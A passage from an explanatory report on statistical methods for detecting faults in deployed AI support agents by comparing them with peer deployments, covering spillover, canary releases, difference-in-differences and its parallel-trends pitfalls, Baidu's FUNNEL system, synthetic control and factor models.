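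However, the estimate of difficulty comes from the models themselves, because a question counts as hard if most of them get it wrong. In another experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict people's incomes. Forty of them, all of one type, seemed uncorrelated when compared only with each other, but their correlation appeared when other types were included. The same problem arises with f(t), since a weakness that everyone shares looks like a property of the question or the day. Jo and colleagues also prove that enough hidden properties of the questions can account for any pattern of agreement. An operator doesn't need to settle the dispute, because peers that fail together will hide one another's failures whatever the reason.

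### Spillover from one deployment to its peers

Spillover, where one deployment's fault changes its peers' readings, often happens because deployments share traffic. Suppose ten servers each receive 100 requests a second and can handle 120. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals, the average response time in seconds is

1 / (capacity − load)

or 50 milliseconds here. If one server fails and a router divides its requests among the other nine, each of them receives about 111 requests a second and its response time rises to about 112 milliseconds. The healthy servers have slowed by equal amounts, so comparing them with each other shows nothing. If the failed server rejects its few remaining requests immediately, it may even have the best response time in the group.

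If a fault changes one deployment's metric by d and its peers' by g, the residual is d − g. Spillover to peers can therefore hide part of a fault or exaggerate it. Suppose a company's refund agent breaks and its escalation rate rises by 16 points. If frustrated customers turn to the company's other agents and raise their rates by 6 points, the residual is 10. If the broken agent instead attracts difficult cases that the other agents would have handled, and the other agents' rates fall by 6 points, the residual is 22.

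Google warns that when new software is tested on part of a service, a bad version can harm the servers used for comparison. Similarly, the rebooting network switch at ByteDance disturbed a whole training job. Routing can also spread an existing fault. In the Claude incident, a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers.

An operator can limit spillover by choosing peers that don't exchange traffic with the deployment or share its equipment. These peers may also be less similar to it on ordinary days, which makes the comparison noisier. Recording request counts alongside error rates also helps, because a sudden fall in requests at one deployment and a rise at the others suggests that traffic has moved.

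### Watching the group as well as its members

The simplest way to find a shared fault is to compare the group's average with its own past, as in the example of 45 agents. But shared shocks count as noise in this comparison, and adding deployments doesn't average them away. With the earlier standard deviations of 2 for shared shocks and 1 for private noise, the average has a standard deviation of 2.02 for ten deployments and 2.00 for 1,000. A shared fault of 4 therefore shifts the average by only about two standard deviations in either group.

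Calendar effects add more noise. *Google SRE工作手册* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2020), the Chinese edition of Google's handbook on running reliable services, gives the example of a Monday release, where comparing behaviour before and after may mean comparing a weekend with working days. Comparing with earlier Mondays instead reduces this noise but requires a longer history.

Comparing a group with its own recent history can also miss a fault that grows slowly across the whole group. If the group's escalation rate rises by half a point every week, it is never more than 1.25 points above the average of the previous four weeks, but after half a year it is 13 points above where it started. The operator should therefore also compare the group with a fixed baseline, although some of that gap will reflect harmless changes in customers and products.

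When the group's average jumps, the first thing to check is the list of recent changes. Anthropic says it lacked a clear way to connect the growing number of complaints to individual changes, and didn't immediately link the increase on 29 August to that day's routing change. A matching date is good evidence only if updates are rare, because every jump will coincide with a change if the vendor changes something every day.

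A group average will also miss any fault that the underlying measurement doesn't detect. Many operators use a language model to judge answers, and the judge may make the same mistakes as the agents. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. If all the agents give the same wrong answer and the judge accepts it, neither the peer comparison nor the group average will reveal the error. Having people check a small random sample of answers would help, though it takes staff time.

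### Keeping an old version for comparison

The operator can distinguish the postal strike from the bad update by running a reference copy, the old version of the agent, on the same conversations. If the strike caused the extra escalations, the old version would escalate about as many of today's conversations as the new one. If the update caused them, the old version would still escalate about 16%, while the new one escalates 32%. With 400 conversations, that difference is more than five standard errors.

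The operator can then examine three differences. The table shows the approximate size of each, in percentage points, if the fault or shock raises escalation by 16 points.

| Cause | Agent minus its peers | Group minus its own past | New version minus old, same conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken settings at one company | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Postal strike | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Bad model update | 0 | 16 | 16 |

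In the first row the old version runs with the same broken settings, so it fails too.

Replaying conversations with the old version is difficult because customers react to what an agent writes, so their recorded replies may not fit the old version's answers. Stopping the replay where the answers diverge avoids this problem, as does using fixed test conversations, but both leave out some of what happens in real use. The limits on test refunds and on the use of customers' messages apply here too. The computing also costs money, and a vendor may withdraw the old version.

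Which version to keep depends on where faults arise. Anthropic's bugs were in its servers and software, so an old model on the same faulty servers could have failed too. In response, Anthropic planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which would reveal routing and hardware problems if the evaluations are sensitive enough.

### Staggering updates

A vendor can also update deployments in stages. In Google's terms, the part of a service that receives a change first is the canary, and the unchanged remainder is the control. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary handles 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail because of it.

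Staggering updates also solves the problem of shared shocks. Suppose a strike raises every deployment's escalation rate by 16 points, while a bad update adds 4 more in the canary. Subtracting the control's change from the canary's change removes the 16 points and leaves the 4. This works even if the strike begins on the day of the update.

A larger canary makes a fault easier to detect but exposes more companies to it. Suppose a vendor updates two of forty companies' agents, and each agent's private noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of 1.45 points, so a 4-point fault is 2.8 standard errors. If the vendor updates twenty agents, the standard error falls to 0.63 points and the same fault is 6.3 standard errors, but ten times as many companies receive the faulty version. Collecting more days of data also improves the smaller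 test, if each day's noise is largely independent.

Waiting delays useful improvements and security fixes, and the vendor has to support two versions in the meantime. A vendor that releases every day can't test each version for a week unless several tests overlap, and Google strongly advises running only one at a time because the results can interfere. Google also suggests using no more than about a dozen measurements, since each needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour. For AI agents, some of those measurements should track behaviour that users may enjoy but that harms them, because OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update against a control group and still approved it.

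Where possible, the vendor should choose at random which companies get an update first. Volunteers may have simpler tasks or more attentive staff than other companies. The operator of a peer monitor also needs to know which companies have the new version, because even a good update can set off false alarms when it arrives in stages.

Even a well-run canary test detects only faults introduced with the change. ACM Queue (2018) describes Google's automated system for these tests, which checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy in absolute terms. A fault already present in both versions cancels out, as in any other peer comparison.

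Companies that buy access to a model usually can't stage its updates themselves. But if the vendor lets them choose a fixed version and doesn't change what it serves under that name, a company with several agents can update one and keep the others on the old version as a control. A company with a single agent would need the vendor to publish when each customer group received the update, or an auditor to collect those dates from many companies.

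## Diverging trends and unequal responses

Subtracting the control group's change, as in a canary test, works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Healthy deployments can break that condition when their usual levels drift apart because one company's business changes, or when the same event affects one deployment more than another.

In the examples below, private noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the peer group is large, and the monitor raises an alarm at a residual of 6 points. Suppose a furniture retailer's support agent escalates 16% of conversations, like its peers. The retailer starts adding made-to-order products, whose buyers ask harder questions, so the agent's escalation rate rises by half a point a week. After twelve weeks the rate reaches 22%, 6 points above its peers, and the monitor raises an alarm even though the agent works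 as well as before.

A drift can also hide a fault. Suppose the retailer instead simplifies its returns policy step by step, and the agent's escalation rate falls by half a point a week, from 16% to 10% over twelve weeks. If the agent then loses access to the order database and its rate rises by 6 points, it returns to 16%, the peer average. The residual is zero, so the monitor misses the fault, though a comparison with the agent's own last few weeks would show the jump at once.

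Unequal responses cause problems only when an event changes the agents' rates. Suppose a postal strike raises the average agent's rate by 8 points. If a parcel company's agent reacts twice as strongly, its rate rises by 16 points and its residual is +8. A bank's agent that doesn't react has a residual of −8. Both residuals are false alarms. By the half-response condition, the bank's agent is better judged by its own history.

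An operator can tell a diverging trend from an unequal response by plotting a deployment's residuals against the date and against the peers' movement. Residuals from a diverging trend build up whatever the peers do, while those from an unequal response come and go with the shocks and change sign when the peers move the other way. The two are harder to tell apart if the shared movement is itself a slow trend. If all the agents get harder questions each month, an agent that responds twice as strongly will drift steadily away from the others. Estimating its shock response can correct that kind of drift, but not drift that comes from a single company's business.

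### Why two rising series look like good peers

An operator who groups deployments by the correlation of their readings will tend to pick those that share a trend, even if they have nothing else in common. The table shows five weeks of escalation rates, in percentage points, for two unrelated agents, one used by a bank and the other by a travel company. The bank is getting more questions about loans, and the travel company has added destinations.

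| Week | Bank | Change | Travel company | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 20 | |
| 2 | 12 | +2 | 22 | +2 |
| 3 | 13 | +1 | 24 | +2 |
| 4 | 15 | +2 | 25 | +1 |
| 5 | 16 | +1 | 26 | +1 |

The correlation between the two rates is 0.98. The correlation between their weekly changes is zero, because the travel company's rate is as likely to rise by 2 when the bank's rises by 1 as when the bank's rises by 2. Statisticians call the 0.98 a spurious correlation.

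This also happens to series that wander at random without a steady trend, as Zhang and Esposito assume an agent's reliability does. A longer record doesn't help, because the correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.5 however long they run. For independent daily noise, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 after 100 days.

Comparing changes instead of levels removes most spurious correlation, but it can also make real peers look unrelated. Suppose two agents share a slow movement that shifts by about 0.5 points a day, and each also has its own noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between their daily changes is only 0.11, because the noise is much larger than the shared movement. The correlation between their four-week changes is 0.78, so it's worth trying several intervals before rejecting a peer.

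Correlation also ignores the size of movements, as Stitch Fix's *Making Causal Impact Analysis Easy* (2016) points out about matching markets. An agent whose rate moves between 10% and 12% can correlate perfectly with one whose rate moves between 10% and 30%, but subtracting one rate from the other would leave most of each shock in the residual.

Cointegration is a stricter requirement. Two wandering series x(t) and y(t) are cointegrated if, for some fixed number c, the combination

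u(t) = y(t) − c × x(t)

stays around a constant level instead of wandering too. The gap can open for a while, but something closes it again. Two agents that serve the same pool of customers might behave like this. If their gap closes by 20% a day, only about 11% of it remains after ten days. To test for cointegration, an analyst estimates c by regression and checks whether u(t) keeps returning to its average. The regression chooses c to make u(t) look as steady as possible, so the test has to demand stronger evidence than it would for a value of c known in advance.

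Five weeks are far too few for such a test. The gap between the bank and the travel company stays at 10 or 11 points throughout, which looks like cointegration, but nothing keeps the gap stable. If the bank's rate levels off and the travel company's continues to rise by 1.5 points a week, the gap will be 6 points wider after four more weeks, enough to cause a false alarm.

Correlated changes don't guarantee a stable gap. Two agents may react similarly to every holiday while the gap between them widens over a year. Each is a good peer for judging a sudden jump in the other, but not for setting a baseline that stays fixed for months.

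### Difference-in-differences and parallel trends

Difference-in-differences, the double subtraction introduced earlier, compares changes around a known date:

estimated effect = (deployment after − deployment before) − (peers after − peers before)

Suppose a company rewrites its agent's instructions and the escalation rate rises from 16% to 26%, while the peers' average rises from 14% to 20%. The estimated effect of the rewrite is 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points.

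*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. The central one, called parallel trends, is that without the rewrite, the agent's rate would have changed by the same amount as its peers' average. Another is that the rewrite had no effect before its official date. If the company had tried the new instructions on some customers the week before, the "before" reading would already include part of the effect.

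If the trends are not parallel and a deployment drifts away from its peers by g points a week, the estimate is wrong by gk, where k is the number of weeks between the midpoints of the before and after periods. With the retailer's drift of half a point a week and four weeks of data on each side, the error is 2 points. Using one week on each side reduces the error to half a point but doubles the standard deviation of the noise. Economists face the same trade-off. Roth and colleagues compare a method that uses only the last period before a change with one that averages all the earlier periods. The averaging method is often more precise but has a larger error if the trends slowly separate.

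The choice of units can also make a normal response look like a fault. Suppose an event raises every agent's escalation rate by half, taking one from 10% to 15% and another from 20% to 30%. In percentage points, the second agent's rate rises by 5 more than the first's, which looks like a fault. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes are equal. Comparing logarithms therefore removes the differences that arise when agents respond in proportion to their usual rates, but it creates a false difference if the event adds the same number of points to every rate. Data from past holidays and outages may show whether responses are proportional or additive.

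Withdrawn deployments can also distort the result. After a bad update, some companies may switch off the agents it harmed most, and the remaining agents will make the update look less harmful than it was. Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated this by making units more likely to leave after bad results. The bias cancelled when units left both groups in this way, but when they left only the group that received the change, the estimated effect was too small by about 0.05 standard deviations. An operator should therefore record which agents companies withdrew, and when.

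### What a check of past trends can show

The obvious test of parallel trends is whether the deployment and its peers moved together before the change. A clear divergence is a good reason to reject the comparison, but finding none is weaker evidence in its favor, because the test may have too little data to detect one. With five weekly averages of daily readings, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the retailer's drift only about 55% of the time. With ten weeks of data, it would detect the drift almost every time, but an agent that changes as often as micro1's interviewer may not be the same system ten weeks later.

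Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* gives a simple example of why this matters. Suppose a change has no real effect, but the gap between the groups being compared changes at a constant rate. There is one comparison before the change and one after, with equal noise in both. If the check before the change detects the trend half the time, the analysis after the change will report a false effect half the time, instead of the intended 5%. Roth also ran simulations based on 12 published economics papers. In the worst case, with a trend that the check would catch half the time, a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

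Passing the check can even make the error worse. Suppose a deployment is drifting upwards relative to its peers, but chance makes its last reading before the change unusually low. The low reading hides the earlier rise, so the deployment passes, and it makes the next reading look like a bigger jump. In most of Roth's simulations, the average error was larger among the samples that passed than among all samples.

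Deployments that have followed perfectly parallel trends may still diverge later. Roth and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which boys' and girls' average heights rise together until about age 13 and then diverge, which could be wrongly attributed to bar mitzvahs. Similarly, if a company launches a complicated new product on the day its AI agent's model is updated, the launch could change the agent's behavior in ways that look like effects of the update. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) states more generally that parallel past trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison.

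The check is more useful if the operator decides beforehand how much divergence is acceptable. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes a test that a comparison passes only if there is good evidence that earlier differences were negligible, so a short, noisy record tends to fail instead of passing by default. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, also set a limit in advance, and widen the confidence interval to allow for a divergence after the change as large as the one before it. They applied this to a reform of local government in Vietnam. Two of the three outcomes passed, and they declined to estimate an effect for the third because its trends had clearly differed before the reform.

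Another option, described by Roth and colleagues, is to calculate how large a harmless divergence would have to be to explain the result. If an agent's weekly movement never differed from its peers' by more than 1.5 points before an update, but differed by 6 points after it, the divergence would have to be four times the largest one on record, ignoring noise. The operator can then judge whether a divergence that large is plausible.

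### Why early adopters are poor peers for late ones

When an operator staggers an update, the deployments still on the old version can serve as a control group until they are updated too. A deployment updated last month is a poor comparison for one updated today, because the update may still be changing the earlier one's behaviour.

Suppose a bad update raises an agent's escalation rate by 1 point in the first month and 5 points in the second, as customers lose patience with the agent. One group of companies gets the update in January and another in February.

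| Group | January effect | February effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated in January | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Updated in February | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Not yet updated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the February group with the early adopters gives an estimated effect of 1 − 4 = −3 points, so the update seems to reduce escalations even though it raised them in both groups. Comparing it with the companies still waiting gives +1, which is correct. The early adopters would have been usable peers if the effect had appeared at once and stayed constant, but users often take time to adjust to a change. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) reports that Microsoft uses difference-in-differences to look for such learning in many of its experiments.

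Economists call these "forbidden comparisons", and a standard regression can include them without the analyst noticing. Roth and colleagues recommend methods that compare only with units the change hasn't reached yet, or never will. It is less clear how often the problem matters in practice. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to replicate 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers, then reran them with two of these methods. The estimated effect changed sign in 14.9% of comparisons with one method and 12.0% with the other. Some of these changes were noise. The estimate changed sign and the difference was statistically significant in only 3.9% and 2.8% of comparisons. The newer methods' standard errors were also 40% and 9% larger on average.

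These figures come from large regressions, where good comparisons can outweigh bad ones. A monitor with five peers, four of them recently updated, has too few good comparisons for that. It should drop the early adopters from the peer group until their readings settle, then re-estimate their usual levels. The last group to receive an update has no peers unaffected by it, so the operator must compare that group with its own history or with a copy of the old version.

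Random assignment to early and late groups makes parallel trends much more credible. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) explains that it spreads seasonal effects and other outside influences evenly over both groups. But random assignment doesn't help if the update changes what the measurement covers. In one experiment described in the paper, the average load time of Microsoft's MSN homepage rose 8.32% after a change that opened links in a new tab, because users no longer needed to press the back button and the fast reloads dropped out of the average. Similarly, suppose an agent escalates 16 of 100 conversations, and an update lets customers settle 20 of the easy ones on a help page. The agent still escalates 16 conversations, but now out of 80, so its rate rises from 16% to 20%. Reporting the number of conversations beside the rate would show why.

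### FUNNEL: software changes at Baidu

*Rapid and Robust Impact Assessment of Software Changes in Large Internet-based Services* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) presented FUNNEL, an early system that used difference-in-differences to judge software changes. The Chinese internet company Baidu was making more than 10,000 such changes a day at the time, and a single one could affect more than 100 measurements, such as page views, response times and memory use. Many of these measurements rise and fall every day regardless of the software.

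FUNNEL works in three steps:

1. It lists the measurements that the change might affect, using the servers that received it and the operators' knowledge of which software modules are related.
2. It searches each measurement for a lasting shift or ramp, using an algorithm that compares the recent pattern with the earlier one. This filters out brief spikes.
3. It applies difference-in-differences to the measurements that shifted. The peers are servers running the same module without the change.

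If page views double every morning on all the servers, the third step cancels the rise. When a change reaches every server at once, FUNNEL compares each server's data with its data from the same time on earlier days. This comparison removes the daily pattern but not the effect of a one-off event, such as breaking news that brings extra visitors.

To test the system, operators labelled 9,982 measurements from 144 past changes, half of which had affected at least one measurement. A journal version by Zhang, Liu and Pei reports an accuracy above 99.7% on historical data and detection delays 38% to 65% shorter than those of earlier methods. In live use on a few dozen services, FUNNEL examined 24,119 changes and about 2.26 million measurements. It found 10,249 shifts caused by 268 of the changes, with a precision of 98.21%. In one case FUNNEL found a faulty upgrade to the advertising system in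 ten minutes, while operators working without its results took an hour and a half.

The precision is more informative than the accuracy because few of the measurements shifted, about 0.5% in live use. Zhang and colleagues do not report recall for the live run, so the number of shifts the method missed is unknown.

Servers that run the same module and share its traffic are also unusually good peers. Mobile network sites are harder to compare because their radio conditions differ. *RANalyzer* (2026), which describes a system for testing network software, warns that difference-in-differences can attribute the effects of changes in these conditions to new code. Support agents with different customers are probably more like the mobile sites than like Baidu's servers.

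*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a later system that Microsoft Azure uses to stop bad software releases before they cause widespread outages. *A Multimodal Intelligent Change Assessment Framework for Microservice Systems* uses language models to help assess software changes, though the models themselves are not being assessed. It reports that in 11 months of real use, its system cut the time needed to respond to and resolve faulty changes by 90%.

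Researchers have applied difference-in-differences to AI services mainly to measure the effects of adopting them. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used it to study Change.org's region-by-region release of an AI writing tool, with one of the methods that avoid forbidden comparisons. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that hadn't yet adopted it or never did. Both papers suggest that the calculation is practical for AI tools released or adopted on staggered dates, but neither tested whether it can identify a faulty deployment.

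### Synthetic control

When no single peer or plain average moves like the deployment, a weighted mixture might. Synthetic control chooses the weights w(j) that make the mixture match the deployment's past as closely as possible:

minimise Σ [y(i,t) − Σ w(j)y(j,t)]² over past days t, with every w(j) ≥ 0 and Σ w(j) = 1

The residual on a new day is the deployment's reading minus the mixture's. If the deployment's usual level is higher or lower than all its peers', the operator can first subtract each deployment's usual level from its readings.

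Suppose three peers have shock responses of 0, 1 and 2, and the deployment has a response of 1.5. A mixture with half its weight on each of the last two peers also has a response of 1.5. When a shock of 4 arrives, the deployment and the mixture both move by 6, so the residual is zero. A plain average of the three peers would move by 4 and leave a residual of 2. The operator doesn't need to know these responses, provided the past contains enough shocks for the weights to reflect them.

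The method assumes that a mixture which matched a deployment in the past will keep matching it as long as the deployment is healthy. The assumption fails if the match was a coincidence, which is likely when there are many peers and few days of data. The bank and the travel company rose in parallel, so they would have matched each other very well for five weeks. Testing the mixture on later data, as with any peer group, guards against coincidental matches.

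The restrictions on the weights limit overfitting, but they also prevent the mixture from reacting more strongly than its most responsive peer. A deployment with a response of 3 would still have a residual of 4 after the same shock. The weights also often concentrate on a few peers, so a fault in one of them can distort the baseline, as it can when weights are based on size.

### Estimating shock responses with a factor model

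A factor model estimates the shared shocks and each deployment's response to them directly. With one shared shock, the residual is

y(i,t) − â(i) − b̂(i)f̂(t)

where the hats mark estimates. The operator obtains them as follows:

1. Take a past period without known faults and subtract each peer's average.
2. Estimate the shared movement f̂(t) from the peers, leaving out the deployment under test.
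3. Regress the deployment's past readings on f̂(t). The intercept is its usual level â(i) and the slope is its shock response b̂(i).
4. Each day, calculate f̂(t) from the peers' new readings and subtract the predicted value from the deployment's reading.

Principal component analysis is a common choice for step 2. It finds the weights w, whose squares sum to one, that maximize the variance of the weighted sum of the series. That variance is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the series. Crépey and colleagues show that the solution is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, and that the eigenvectors with the next largest eigenvalues give further patterns. RANalyzer describes a simpler approach from earlier work on mobile networks, which doesn't estimate the shared movement. It fits a regression between a site's performance and that of its control sites before a change, then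 uses the control sites' performance after the change to predict the site's.

Unlike synthetic control, a factor model can handle a deployment that responds more strongly than any of its peers. But it assumes that the response stays constant, and a rewritten prompt or a new group of customers can change how strongly the deployment responds. A record with few shocks also gives a poor estimate of the response, as the earlier example with 30 quiet days showed.

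Using too many patterns can hide a fault if the deployment under test is among the series that define them. If there is only one real shared shock but the operator keeps two patterns, the second will capture the largest remaining movement, which may be a fault in a single deployment. The model then subtracts that fault as if it were normal.

A healthy deployment's residuals should average zero. The table shows their actual averages with the same three peers, assuming the operator has estimated the weights and responses perfectly.

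| Situation | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of 1.5, shock of 4 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Response of 3, shock of 4 | +8 | +4 | 0 |
| New drift of 6 points at one company | +6 | +6 | +6 |

None of the three methods removes the drift in the last row, because no peer's readings contain it. The operator could add a straight-line trend to that deployment's baseline, but this would remove the drift whether it came from a change in the product range or a slowly worsening fault. Nobody can determine from the readings alone whether the cause is the retailer's made-to-order furniture or a failing agent, so somebody has to read a sample of the conversations or ask the retailer what it has started selling.
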